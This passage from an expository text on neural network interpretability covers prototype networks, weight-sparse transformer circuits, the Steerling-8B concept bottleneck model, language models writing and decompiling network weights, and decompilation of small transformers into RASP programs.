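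The inputs are another obstacle. The racing program received engine speed and track position as ready-made numbers. The network that VIPER copied for Pong worked from the screen image, but the tree received seven numbers that Bastani and colleagues had already extracted from it, such as the ball's position and speed. For tasks with more complex inputs, Baugh and colleagues put additional network layers before the logical part to turn the input into true-or-false features. This makes the rules readable, but a network still defines the features they refer to.

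## Networks with readable parts built in: bird photographs and language models

A network that works with photographs or text usually has to find the features itself, starting from pixels or pieces of words. Rudin thinks her advice can still work in these cases. She suggests asking what people in a field would accept as an explanation, then designing the network so that its own calculation has that form. She helped build a network that identifies birds this way. Others have since tried something similar with language models, either by removing nearly all of a model's weights or by training it to work with a list of named concepts.

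### Why it is not enough to highlight part of an image

The usual post-hoc explanation of an image network is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the output. Rudin illustrates its weakness with a photograph of a Siberian husky. The network scores the photograph for every category it has learned, so one can draw a map for any of them, including wrong ones. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the husky map might conclude that the network had recognised the dog, but the flute map is equally good evidence that it had recognised a flute.

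Saliency maps tend to highlight edges, and a photograph has the same edges whichever category the map is meant to explain. Rudin complains that researchers usually show only the map for the correct category, which hides this problem. A network that was always wrong could produce maps that look just as convincing.

Knowing which part of an image a network used is sometimes enough to catch a mistake. Rudin mentions a network that read chest X-rays partly by picking up the word "portable" in the image, which recorded the type of X-ray machine. She accepts that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this, because a highlighted word is suspicious whatever the network does with it. If the explanation highlights the lungs, a doctor learns much less, since a good network and a bad one would both use the lungs.

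### Comparing a bird with other birds

People who explain how they identified a bird often point to parts of it and say what each part resembles. Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li, Rudin and colleagues built a network that classifies photographs by making such comparisons:

1. The layers of an ordinary image network turn each part of the photograph into a list of numbers.
2. During training, an extra layer at the end picks out parts of the training photographs as prototypes for each species, such as a typical head or typical feathers of a blue jay.
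3. The network also learns a way of measuring how similar two image parts are.
4. For a new photograph, it finds the parts that are most similar to the prototypes.
5. It multiplies each similarity by a weight, adds up the results for each species, and chooses the species with the highest total.

In Rudin's example, the network identifies a clay-coloured sparrow. One prototype seems to match the bird's head, another its throat, a third its feathers, and the last its abdomen and leg. A heat map for each prototype shows which part of the new photograph matched it.

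The last two steps are easy to follow with some invented numbers for two species:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow, head | 5.0 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow, throat | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Chipping sparrow, head | 3.5 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Chipping sparrow, throat | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The clay-coloured sparrow scores higher, 9.0 to 7.2, and the whole difference comes from the head. A saliency map could have highlighted the head for both species without revealing this. The table is also faithful, because the network adds up these numbers to reach its answer.

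Rudin writes that these networks are harder to train than ordinary ones, but have so far been about as accurate as the networks they were made from. If that holds more widely, her claim about accuracy would apply to photographs as well as to tables of meaningful features.

But the table doesn't explain why the head scored 5.0 against one prototype and 3.5 against the other. Those numbers come from the earlier layers, which are as hard to read as in any other image network. The network may have matched the colour, the lighting or the blurred leaves behind the bird, though a birdwatcher who sees the two heads side by side will probably assume that it matched the stripes or the shape of the beak. Training rewards the network for naming the right species, and nothing in the five steps requires its measure of similarity to agree with a person's. It could give a low similarity to two heads that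 look alike to a person, or a high one to two that look different. One could test this by changing only the colour of a photograph, or only its sharpness, and checking how far each similarity falls.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal from semantic faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if its parts belong to the computation and let us predict what happens when someone changes them. It is semantically faithful if the descriptions people attach to those parts are accurate. The prototype network is causally faithful in its final steps, but the description "this head looks like that head" could be inaccurate even though the arithmetic is right.

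### A language model with most of its weights removed

Making only the last step of a network readable leaves the earlier steps opaque. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make every step readable, though only in small models (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*).

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each position in the list is a channel. The layers read from these channels and add to them. Some layers work on one token at a time, using hidden units like those in the exclusive-or network. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

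In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost every weight is non-zero, so each unit is connected to almost every channel. A single unit can respond to several unrelated things, possibly because the network overlaps concepts to store more of them than it has units (the superposition hypothesis). Gao and colleagues therefore limited the connections by setting all but the largest weights in every layer to zero after each training step. They tightened the limit gradually during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained non-zero.

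They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. An automatic procedure learned which units and channels to keep and froze all the others at their average activation. The remaining circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the correct continuation a probability of about 86%.

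They then compared a sparse and a dense model that were equally good at predicting code in general, and found that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, averaged over the tasks. They also did the reverse, freezing only the circuit and leaving the rest of the sparse model intact. The model's performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

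### How the model closes a string

The smallest circuit they describe in full has 12 nodes (units and channel connections) and 9 edges (the non-zero weights between them). Its task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. It does this in two stages.

First, an early layer computes two numbers for the token that opens the string. The "quote detector" is positive for either kind of quotation mark, and the "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

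An attention layer then carries the second number to the end of the string. The last token has a query, and each earlier token has a key and a value, all single numbers here. The layer multiplies the query by each key and gives each token a share of attention proportional to e raised to that product. In this circuit, the query is always the same positive number, the key is the quote detector, and the value is the quote type.

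Suppose the query is 4, and the key is 2 for the opening mark and 0 for nine other tokens. The opening mark then gets e^8 / (e^8 + 9), or 99.7% of the attention. If its value is +1, the layer writes about +1 at the end of the string, and this raises the score of the double mark. If the value is −1, the single mark wins. (These numbers are invented, but the steps are those of the circuit.)

This circuit comes close to the exclusive-or network, in which every unit had a name and a person could run the whole program by hand, but its names are less reliable. Gao and colleagues checked what the nodes respond to in the rest of the training data and found that only some have exactly the same meaning there. The circuit's main components also have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine of them. "Quote detector" therefore describes a unit's role in this task well, but may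 not fully describe what the unit does elsewhere.

### Predicting a mistake from a circuit

Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A flat list such as [5, 3, 11] needs one, and a list at the end of another list needs two. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found works like this:

1. A detector comes on at every opening bracket.
2. An attention layer gives all the tokens so far an equal share of attention, and so computes the average of the detector.
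3. A second attention layer compares this average with a threshold. If the average is higher, the model writes two brackets.

So the model doesn't exactly count brackets. It measures how common they are in the text so far. Suppose that the threshold is 0.07. After 20 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.05, and a nested list with two has 0.10, so the model gets both right. But the same rule implies two kinds of mistake:

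- A stray opening bracket in a comment above a flat list raises the average. With two brackets in 24 tokens it is 0.083, and the model should wrongly write two closing brackets.
- A long nested list lowers the average. With two brackets in 40 tokens it is 0.05, and the model should wrongly write one.

Gao and colleagues tested both predictions on the complete model, not just the extracted circuit, and the model made both predicted mistakes. The averages above are invented, but the real model's failures on long lists followed the fall in the measured average.

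This is better evidence for an explanation than a match on familiar cases. "The model keeps track of open brackets" would also fit short, tidy lists, just as "at least one but not both" and "an odd number" both fit exclusive-or. But that account and the circuit lead to different predictions for stray brackets and long lists, and the model behaved as the circuit implied. Someone who relied on the more natural bracket-tracking account would have trusted the model on those inputs, where it fails.

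The published circuit of seven nodes and four edges is a simplification. The researchers removed and merged some redundant parts by hand, and their description leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 units in other layers. The channels they describe have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have another 1,217. The researchers think the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

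Gao and colleagues could only partly interpret a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. The variable's type determines how the code should add something to it. One attention layer copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it. When the name appears again, a later layer uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. Each of the three tasks took a researcher about a day. The results are a good sign for the method, but the researchers chose these tasks because they looked simple, even for a small model.

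### What sparse weights cost

In these models, accuracy and readability do conflict, at least for a given size, because removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models with the same number of non-zero weights did better on both. But Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing readability.

The bigger obstacle is computing power. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and slow at picking out scattered ones. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Better software could close some of the gap, but Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as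 dense ones. They conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the ability of the best language models. They also raise the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case even unlimited computing power would not help.

They hope to use sparse models to study dense ones instead. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. They then gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's activation for quote type, and used a bridge to apply that change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect, and they describe both as at least partially successful.

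This turns the sparse model into a post-hoc explanation of the dense one, which is what Rudin wanted to avoid. It is a more demanding surrogate than LIME because it has to match the dense model's activations at every layer as well as its output. But a bridge can still map activations between the two models inaccurately, so anyone who relies on the sparse model to explain the dense one has to check how closely they match.

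### A language model with named concepts

The company Guide Labs took the opposite approach with Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model that it described in August 2026. Most of the network is an ordinary dense transformer, and only the step just before the output has a readable form.

The design is a version of the concept bottleneck, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020. In its original form, a network first estimates how strongly each of a list of named concepts is present in the input, and then predicts the answer from those estimates alone. No list of concepts covers everything in a text, so Madsen and colleagues added two other components. For each token, Steerling-8B divides the transformer's final list of numbers, h, into three parts:

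h = k + u + ε

Here k comes from concepts with names, u from concepts without names that the model learns for itself, and ε is whatever remains. The named part is a weighted sum:

k = a1K1 + a2K2 + … + anKn

where each a is between 0 and 1 and gives the strength of a concept, and each K is a list of numbers, or direction, that belongs to that concept. The model then scores every token y it might write:

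score(y) = k·Wy + u·Wy + ε·Wy

Wy is a list of weights for that token, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. Since the score is a sum, we can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to it. For example, the score of "goal" might be 3.0, with 1.8 from the concept "football", 0.2 from other named concepts, 0.7 from unnamed ones and 0.3 from the remainder. Setting "football" to zero and leaving the other parts unchanged lowers the score by exactly 1.8.

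The list has 33,732 labels. To make it, Madsen and colleagues used a language model to tag 44 million short passages, which gave about 14 million different tags. They grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Nearly all the labels are topics, but about 80 describe tone and a few dozen cover other things. A smaller network then labelled the passages in the training data so that Steerling-8B could learn which concepts go with which text.

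A language model's names for concepts could sound sensible without meaning much, so the company tested them on people. Nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label, and tried to name what the words had in common. In 55% of responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% that the words did not. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. On a scale of 1 to 5, the language model's names averaged 3.98, names written by people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less.

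This is fairly good evidence that the names are accurate, though the sample is small. It tests whether a name fits the labelled passages, but the model could still use the concept differently. To check how the model uses each concept, the company took the tokens that the concept's direction favours most and had a language model rate how well they matched the name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5 for the model before it was trained to follow instructions and 3.81 afterwards.

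### Does readability get cheaper with size?

Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept step, over a thousandfold range of computing power. Ten times as much computing reduced the loss of a standard language model by about 13% without the concept step and about 15% with it. For models that fill in blanks, as Steerling-8B does, the figures were 11% and 15%. So the extra loss from the concept step did not grow with scale.

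They warn that the steeper improvement is partly an artefact. The list of concepts stays the same size, so it accounts for about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. Their measures of interpretability also improved with computing power, although the fit was loose.

The comparison with other companies' models is less clear. The average scores, calculated from the company's tables, are:

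| Version | Steerling-8B | Average of peers | Range of peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (seven tests) | 51.6 | 57.8 | 48.2–67.3 |
| After instruction training (six tests) | 33.6 | 45.4 | 27.9–55.4 |

The company says that the base model comes within about 10% of peers trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and the first row supports this. The version that follows instructions is about 26% below its peers. These peers differ in training data as well as design, so neither row isolates how much the concepts reduce performance. The experiment with matched small models measures that reduction better. The peers are also older models of about the same size, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and are far from the strongest available in 2026.

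### What goes through without a name

The three parts always add up to h, because the remainder, ε, is defined as whatever the other two leave out. One could divide the final numbers of any network just as exactly. The division only explains something if the named part accounts for a good share of h. Madsen and colleagues say that a large remainder would make the division exact but practically uninformative. During training they dropped the remainder at random so that the model would learn to do without it. They considered removing it altogether but kept it because the model performed too poorly without it.

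Their main measure of success is the concept contribution, which averages this fraction over many predictions:

(|k·Wy| + |u·Wy|) / (|k·Wy| + |u·Wy| + |ε·Wy|)

The result was 0.88 for the base model and 0.89 after instruction training. The formula counts named and unnamed concepts together, so 0.88 doesn't mean that named concepts explain 88% of the output. If the sizes were 7.8 for named concepts, 1.0 for unnamed concepts and 1.2 for the remainder, the result would be 0.88. Swapping the first two sizes would give the same result, but a reader could follow most of the prediction in the first case and hardly any of it in the second. The model has about three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and for each token it uses up to 128 unnamed and 32 named. A person could study the unnamed concepts and name them, but those names would be post-hoc explanations and would need the usual checks.

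A concept's name can also describe only part of what the concept does. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender, a problem known as leakage. In a milder case from their own results, they tried to suppress the concept "academic and commercial publishing" by subtracting its contribution, and unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The concept had been making those words less likely, which its name doesn't suggest. They avoided this by subtracting only the concept's positive contributions, though its name remained incomplete.

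The names also don't explain how the model arrives at them. If "football" has a strength of 0.9, that number comes from the dense transformer underneath, which is no more readable than any other. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim people can understand the whole model. They offer two other tools for the earlier stages. One ranks the words of the prompt by their effect on the output, measured against a blank. Because Steerling-8B learned by filling in blanks, a blank is a normal input for it, which makes the ranking more trustworthy than in most language models. But the ranking is still a saliency map for text, so it shows which words mattered but not what the model did with them. The other tool finds similar passages in the training data, but the company doesn't claim that those passages caused the output.

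In a steering experiment, an exact account of the model's last step did not tell the researchers how the model would react to a change a few layers earlier, in the unreadable part. After the main training run, they tried to make the model write about a chosen concept by adding the concept's direction to the model's internal numbers in the layers before the concept step. For about a third of the concepts, generally the rarer ones, the concept never became active, however much of the direction they added. The model's training had not included such changes. The researchers then trained it specifically to respond to them, and a language model's rating of how well the chosen concept came through rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

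### Finding and correcting a mistake

The three designs make different parts of a network readable:

| Design | What people can read | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype network | Which training photographs counted, where they matched and how much each one added | How the network measures similarity |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Almost every step of a few simple tasks | Most of what the model does outside those tasks |
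| Steerling-8B | How much each named concept adds to the score of each word | How the model works out the concepts, and what the unnamed parts mean |

The pneumonia researchers wanted a readable model to find patterns they had not thought to look for. A prototype network trained on chest X-rays might well use the word "portable" as a prototype, which a doctor would notice at once. But it might instead use an ordinary-looking patch of lung and match it to other images by a slight difference in brightness between two X-ray machines. A doctor comparing the patches would see two pictures of lungs and find nothing wrong.

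Sparse circuits can reveal mistakes of this second kind, as the bracket circuit did. But so far researchers have had to choose a task before looking for its circuit, which makes it harder to find problems nobody suspected.

Steerling-8B is the only one of the three large enough for general use, and it also allows a kind of repair. Suppose a similar model trained on hospital records had learned that asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous. If the model used a concept named "asthma" to predict this, a doctor could see that concept and suppress it, much as one can redraw a curve in the additive model. But the unnamed concepts might carry the same information, just as wheezing could stand in for asthma in the pneumonia data. Madsen and colleagues train the model to keep the named and unnamed parts separate, but their penalty covers only linear relationships between them. Their measure of the remaining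 overlap also rose from 1.5 to 2.9 when they trained the model to follow instructions, so suppressing a named concept may remove less from that version than the name suggests.

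## Networks that can be translated back into code

The prototype network, the sparse transformer and Steerling-8B all use unusual design or training to make part of a network readable. In 2026 researchers also found networks whose weights they could translate into a short program that behaves the same way, a process they call decompilation. A decompiled program is meant to describe what the network itself computes, unlike VIPER's tree, which was newly trained to copy a network's choices. Because decompilation works for some networks, numerical weights can't be inherently unreadable. It fails for others, and comparing the two groups helps show where the opacity comes from.

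### A network that nobody trained

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra for a network that plays a miniature version of Breakout, a video game in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks. Astra received the rules and the game's source code, and had to write out every weight in a single reply, without training the network, running any code or testing the result. Takehi and colleagues call this weight-space programming.

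The network has 600 inputs describing a board of 10 × 10 squares, two hidden layers of 32 units, and six outputs for the possible actions, for a total of 20,486 weights including biases. It scored 517 points, while a network of the same shape scored 25 after 500 million steps of training with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment three times and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They suspect that the trained network was a weak baseline, because another group reported 679 for a carefully tuned PPO network, though that group may have scored the game differently. So the result doesn't show that writing weights beats training them. They also asked Astra for networks for two versions of the game that exist nowhere else, one with left and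 right swapped and one upside down. The new networks averaged 515 on the versions they were made for, where the network for the normal game scored almost nothing. Astra therefore can't have been reproducing a Breakout network from its training data.

Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are not zero, and the network uses only six of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of these track which way the ball is moving. The other four predict the column where it will land, allowing for bounces off the side walls. For example, suppose the columns run from 1 to 10, and the ball is in column 7, moving one column to the right for each row it falls, with five rows to go. Without the wall it would land in column 12. The wall turns it back at column 10, so it lands in column 8. The second layer compares the landing column with the paddle. In words, the whole program is roughly:

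IF the ball will land to the left of the paddle THEN move left
IF the ball will land to the right of the paddle THEN move right

The bricks play no part in it.

This arithmetic behaves like a list of rules because the weights are large. In a unit with the S-shaped curve described earlier, 1/(1 + e^−s), s might be a weight times the number of columns between the landing point and the paddle. With a weight of 0.08, the unit's activation is 0.52 for a distance of one column and 0.58 for four, so later units receive a slightly different number in every situation. With a weight of 500, the activation is practically 1 for any distance to the right and practically 0 for any distance to the left. The weights into the second layer of Astra's network are all in the hundreds, up to 1,000, and that layer's units work as switches in much the same way.

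### From the weights back to Python

Goworek and colleagues then gave the finished network to two language models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to translate it into Python. The models had the weights and the rules of the game. They could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four.

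Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tested. Over 1,000 games, both averaged 502.9 points, as did the network. The two models also described the units alike, and their descriptions matched the design notes that Astra wrote along with the weights. The match with the notes is stronger evidence than the matching moves, because it checks the intermediate steps against a known design.

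The models also decompiled networks that weaker language models had written, with scores of 14 and 1, and the resulting programs reproduced those networks' bad moves in every state tested. A program that simply played Breakout sensibly might have matched a good network, but it would have failed this test. The models also decompiled Astra's network without any information about the game.

An explanation this faithful makes the network unnecessary, as one would expect from Rudin's argument. Goworek and colleagues say code is still the better way to express a strategy, because every language model they tested scored higher with a Python program than with a network.

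### Written weights and trained weights

The written networks look very different from one that Goworek and colleagues examined after training with PPO:

| | Written by Astra | Written by Opus 5.5 | Trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights other than zero | 4% | 6% | nearly all |
| Median size of these | 10 | 30 | 0.08 |
| Largest | 1,000 | 108 | below 9 |

*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) calls a trained controller a black box because nobody can explain why any single number in it has its value. In Astra's network, each number has its value because a particular step of the strategy requires it.

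Language models can get some information from trained weights. Astra and Opus 5.5 correctly named the game in all 12 attempts on four trained networks, and did no better than chance after the researchers shuffled the weights. But each input to these networks stands for a labelled square of the board, so large weights show where on the board things happen. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) turned the first layer into a heat map with a few lines of code, and thought people could recognise most of the games from it.

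To test whether Astra could work out more than a game's layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games not in the original study. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. It also usually missed how the other two games worked. The comparison with decompilation is uneven because Astra could use Python to analyse the Breakout weights but had no tools in this test.

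*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) makes a closer comparison, testing written and trained weights in the same network on the same games. The network had about 57,000 parameters, and the games were 20 unpublished puzzle games. Language models read each game's source code and wrote either weights for this network or a Python program. The four strongest models' programs solved 97–100% of attempts on new levels, so programs can clearly solve these games. The weights Astra wrote solved 56%. Weights trained on the levels shown to the language models solved at most 11%.

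The trained networks had less information, since the source code shows rules that a handful of levels do not, so Lehmann also trained the network on the test levels themselves. It then solved 90% of attempts, but only 26% when he swapped the colours, which made no difference to the performance of Astra's written weights. The first layers help to explain this difference. Most channels that read colour in the written networks treat many colours alike or repeat one detector for several colours, whereas every channel in a trained network treats each of the 16 colours differently. Training produced a network that depended on details irrelevant to the rules, even though a short program existed for these games and the network had room for a good solution.

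When Lehmann let the language models design their own networks, 93% of the parameters were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. He calls these networks "programs in network form". *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) came to a similar conclusion with Claude. The networks Claude wrote for simple control tasks all implemented textbook controllers.

Ordinary training seems unlikely to find weights like these. When Lehmann reset the weights in Astra's own designs and trained them from scratch, the networks succeeded in about 1% of attempts, compared with 89% for the written weights. Many of the designs have units whose slope is zero at the start, so they give gradient descent no gradient to follow, like the threshold units described earlier. When he tried to improve written weights in the fixed network with PPO, their success rate fell from 51% to 4%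 by the first checkpoint. Random changes of the same size lowered it about as much.

### A task without a short program

Goworek and colleagues also tested handwritten digit recognition, which is easy for trained networks but hard to write rules for. Astra again had to write every weight in one reply, for a network with 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 32 units and ten outputs. Astra did not see any of the images.

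| Method | Digits recognised |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% |
| Weights written by Astra (average of three networks) | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Trained network of the same shape | 96.7% |

Astra used the same plan each time. The first layer detects ink in regions such as strokes, bars and the insides of loops. The second layer matches the first layer's output against several imagined ways of drawing each digit. The networks recognised 74–86% of the 0s and 1s, but only 17–23% of the 9s.

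The rule "a 9 is a loop on top of a stroke" is true, but it omits most of what is needed to recognize a 9, such as how far the stroke may lean, how wide a gap the loop may have, and where a 9 turns into a 4. People decide such cases without being able to state the rule they use, and any attempt to write one soon needs many exceptions. In Breakout, by contrast, "move to where the ball will land" covers almost everything the player has to do.

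Astra scored low partly because it had no data. But the template method used the same training images as the trained network and still scored 15 points lower. The template method's code is only a few lines long, but it relies on ten average images of 784 numbers each. A person can at least look at those images. The trained network has 26,506 weights, and code that only multiplies and adds them would explain nothing. A shorter program may exist, but the obvious simple programs are much less accurate.

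### Programs for transformers

In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published a programming language called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), in which each instruction corresponds to something a transformer can do:

- *Select* decides, for each position, which positions to look at.
- *Aggregate* averages the information found there.
- *Elementwise* operations calculate something at each position separately.

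The first two describe an attention layer, and the third describes the hidden units that work on one token at a time.

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, compiles a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that carries out the program. Researchers know in advance how these networks work, so they can check whether an interpretability method finds the right answer. Several groups recovered RASP programs from Tracr's networks, but as with Astra's Breakout network, someone had put each program there beforehand.

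Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked with transformers trained in the usual way. These were small networks with up to four layers, and each learned a single task, such as sorting numbers or recognising balanced brackets. The method has three steps:

1. Rewrite the whole network as a program in a version of RASP.
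2. Remove every part of the program that a constant can replace with little effect on the output.
3. Replace the remaining tables of learned numbers with standard operations, such as "same token" or "previous position", wherever the program still behaves like the network.

The first step is exact as long as the method can replace the transformer's layer normalisation with a fixed scaling. Layer normalisation repeatedly rescales the network's internal numbers by an amount that depends on the input. Huang and colleagues train the fixed scaling to preserve the network's output, and the decompilation fails if they can't find one that does.

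The rewritten program can have millions of lines. It starts with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. Each attention head (an independent part of an attention layer) can make an averaged copy of every existing variable, and the hidden units can then transform every variable. With four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20, 200 and 2,000. In the fourth layer, each head may compare any of the 2,000 variables with any other, which takes 4 × 2,000², or 16 million lines. For one such network, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, pruning reduced the complete program from 16,201,616 lines to three. For a single-layer network trained on the same task, it reduced the program from 56 lines to three.

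Huang and colleagues count decompilation as successful if the program agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs. To agree on an input, it must make the same prediction at every position on which they trained the network. This is a demanding test for long sequences, but the program can still be wrong about the network on up to one input in ten. A user of a recovered RASP program would therefore face a mild version of Rudin's objection, that an imperfect explanation fails on some inputs and the user doesn't know which. The Breakout programs did not disagree with the network in any of the states tested.

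### How one transformer checks brackets

One of the networks learned to continue strings of brackets that may be nested up to four deep. At each point it has to predict which tokens may come next: an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end of the string. The recovered program has four lines:

1. Look at all tokens so far equally, and calculate what share of them are start markers, opening brackets and closing brackets.
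2. Apply a function to these three shares.
3. Turn the result into a score for each possible next token.
4. Allow the tokens whose scores are high enough.

The function in line 2 does most of the work. It allows an opening bracket if (opening − closing) is less than 4 × start, a closing bracket if opening is greater than closing, and the end if the two are equal. Every string has exactly one start marker, so the shares are easy to calculate:

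| Brackets so far | Start | Opening | Closing | Opening − closing | 4 × start | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 4/3 | opening, end |
| ( | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 4/4 | opening, closing |
| ( ( ( ( | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4/5 | 4/5 | closing |

The sparse transformer described earlier also averaged its brackets, but it made mistakes on long lists because it compared the average with a fixed threshold. This network compares the brackets with the start marker, whose share shrinks at the same rate as each bracket's when the string grows. After 60 opening and 56 closing brackets, the difference is 4/117 and the limit is 4 × 1/117, so the network again rejects a fifth level. Huang and colleagues trained it on strings of up to 50 tokens, and it was right on 98.3% of strings with 101 to 150 tokens.

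The function in line 2 is still learned, because no standard operation replaced it. Huang and colleagues worked out its rule by feeding it sample shares and looking at the results. The rule therefore describes the function's behaviour, and it could be wrong for shares they did not try.

Other programs consist entirely of standard operations. In one task, a network has to copy a list in which no number occurs twice. At every position, it records which number came just before. To continue the copy, it finds the position where the preceding number equals the current one and writes the number at that position. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 23, it finds the position preceded by 23 and writes 6. The program also shows why the numbers must not repeat, since a second 23 could produce two matches.

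### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained every network on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested it on inputs of up to 150. Success at decompilation largely followed success on the longer inputs:

| Tasks | Decompiled, if some network handled longer inputs | Decompiled, if none did |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms such as sorting, counting and copying | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

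This fits an earlier conjecture that a transformer generalises to longer inputs if a short RASP program can solve the task. A short program, such as the one for brackets, works the same way at any length. A network that has learned many separate patterns for short inputs can't apply them to long ones, and it contains no short program to extract.

The result could be partly an artefact, because networks that fail on long inputs may behave erratically there, and a program has to match their errors too. Huang and colleagues therefore took six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens and poor beyond that, and compared programs with them on the short inputs alone. Three could then be decompiled. For the other three, replacing layer normalisation still destroyed the match, so the researchers could not turn the method those networks used on short inputs into a program.

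A network that generalises well can still be impossible for the method to translate into code. The method failed on the network for brackets nested up to three deep, which was perfect at every length tested, but worked on those for limits of two, four and twelve. A limit of three needs no harder program than a limit of four. Either this network uses a more complicated algorithm than the networks for nearby limits, or it uses a similar one that relies on layer normalisation and that the translation method can't express.

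### Is it the learning or the task?

These cases show that being made of numbers is not enough to make a network opaque, since Astra's Breakout network consists only of numbers and translates exactly into a few rules. The two remaining possible explanations are that training produces weights nobody can read, or that the tasks people use networks for have no compact description.

Training cannot be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues decompiled networks trained in the ordinary way, but it clearly matters. They trained ten networks to count from one number to another, a task with a very short program, and varied only the random numbers used in training. Only one network generalised to longer inputs, and it was also the only one they could decompile. The number was seven out of ten for copying and all ten for finding the most frequent character. The ten networks for each task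 had the same design, so any difference among them must come from where training ended up.

The digit test and a larger set of tests both suggest that the difficulty comes more from the task than from the weights being learned. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave Astra 1,461 problems, such as repairing a damaged network or merging two networks into one. It solved all 478 in which the researchers had constructed the weights with a program. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved learned weights, but 228 of the failures also depended on how a network behaves on real data that Astra couldn't see, mostly photographs. Among problems with learned weights, Astra failed 31% of those that depended on such data and only 6% of those that didn't.

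In one of the failures, Astra had to merge pairs of similar dog or cat breeds into single classes by editing a network's last layer. It averaged the weights for the two breeds. This failed because a photograph shows only one of the breeds, and the average gives either of them a lower score. The mistake came mainly from a wrong assumption about the pictures, which examining the weights alone did not correct, rather than from unreadable numbers.

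These problems test whether a model can answer questions about a network or modify it, which isn't the same as explaining it. Models are also improving quickly. Astra solved one of 15 photograph problems chosen from the tasks where it had done worst, and its successor, Astra 6.2, solved 14.

The evidence best supports the view that either cause can make a network opaque. Where a short program exists, the remedy may be to train several networks and keep one that can be translated into code, or to write the program directly and use no network, as Lehmann recommends for his games. Neither remedy helps with handwritten digits, where even a network with a known design recognised only half of the images.

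A failed translation doesn't show which cause is responsible. Whether a program is short also depends on the language it is written in. One line of Python can tell whether the number of ones in a string is odd, but a short RASP program for this may not exist, and none of the transformers that Huang and colleagues trained learned to do it at every length. A network may also have learned a short method that is missing from the researchers' library of operations, or one that nobody has thought of.

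## Modular addition: one network, several explanations

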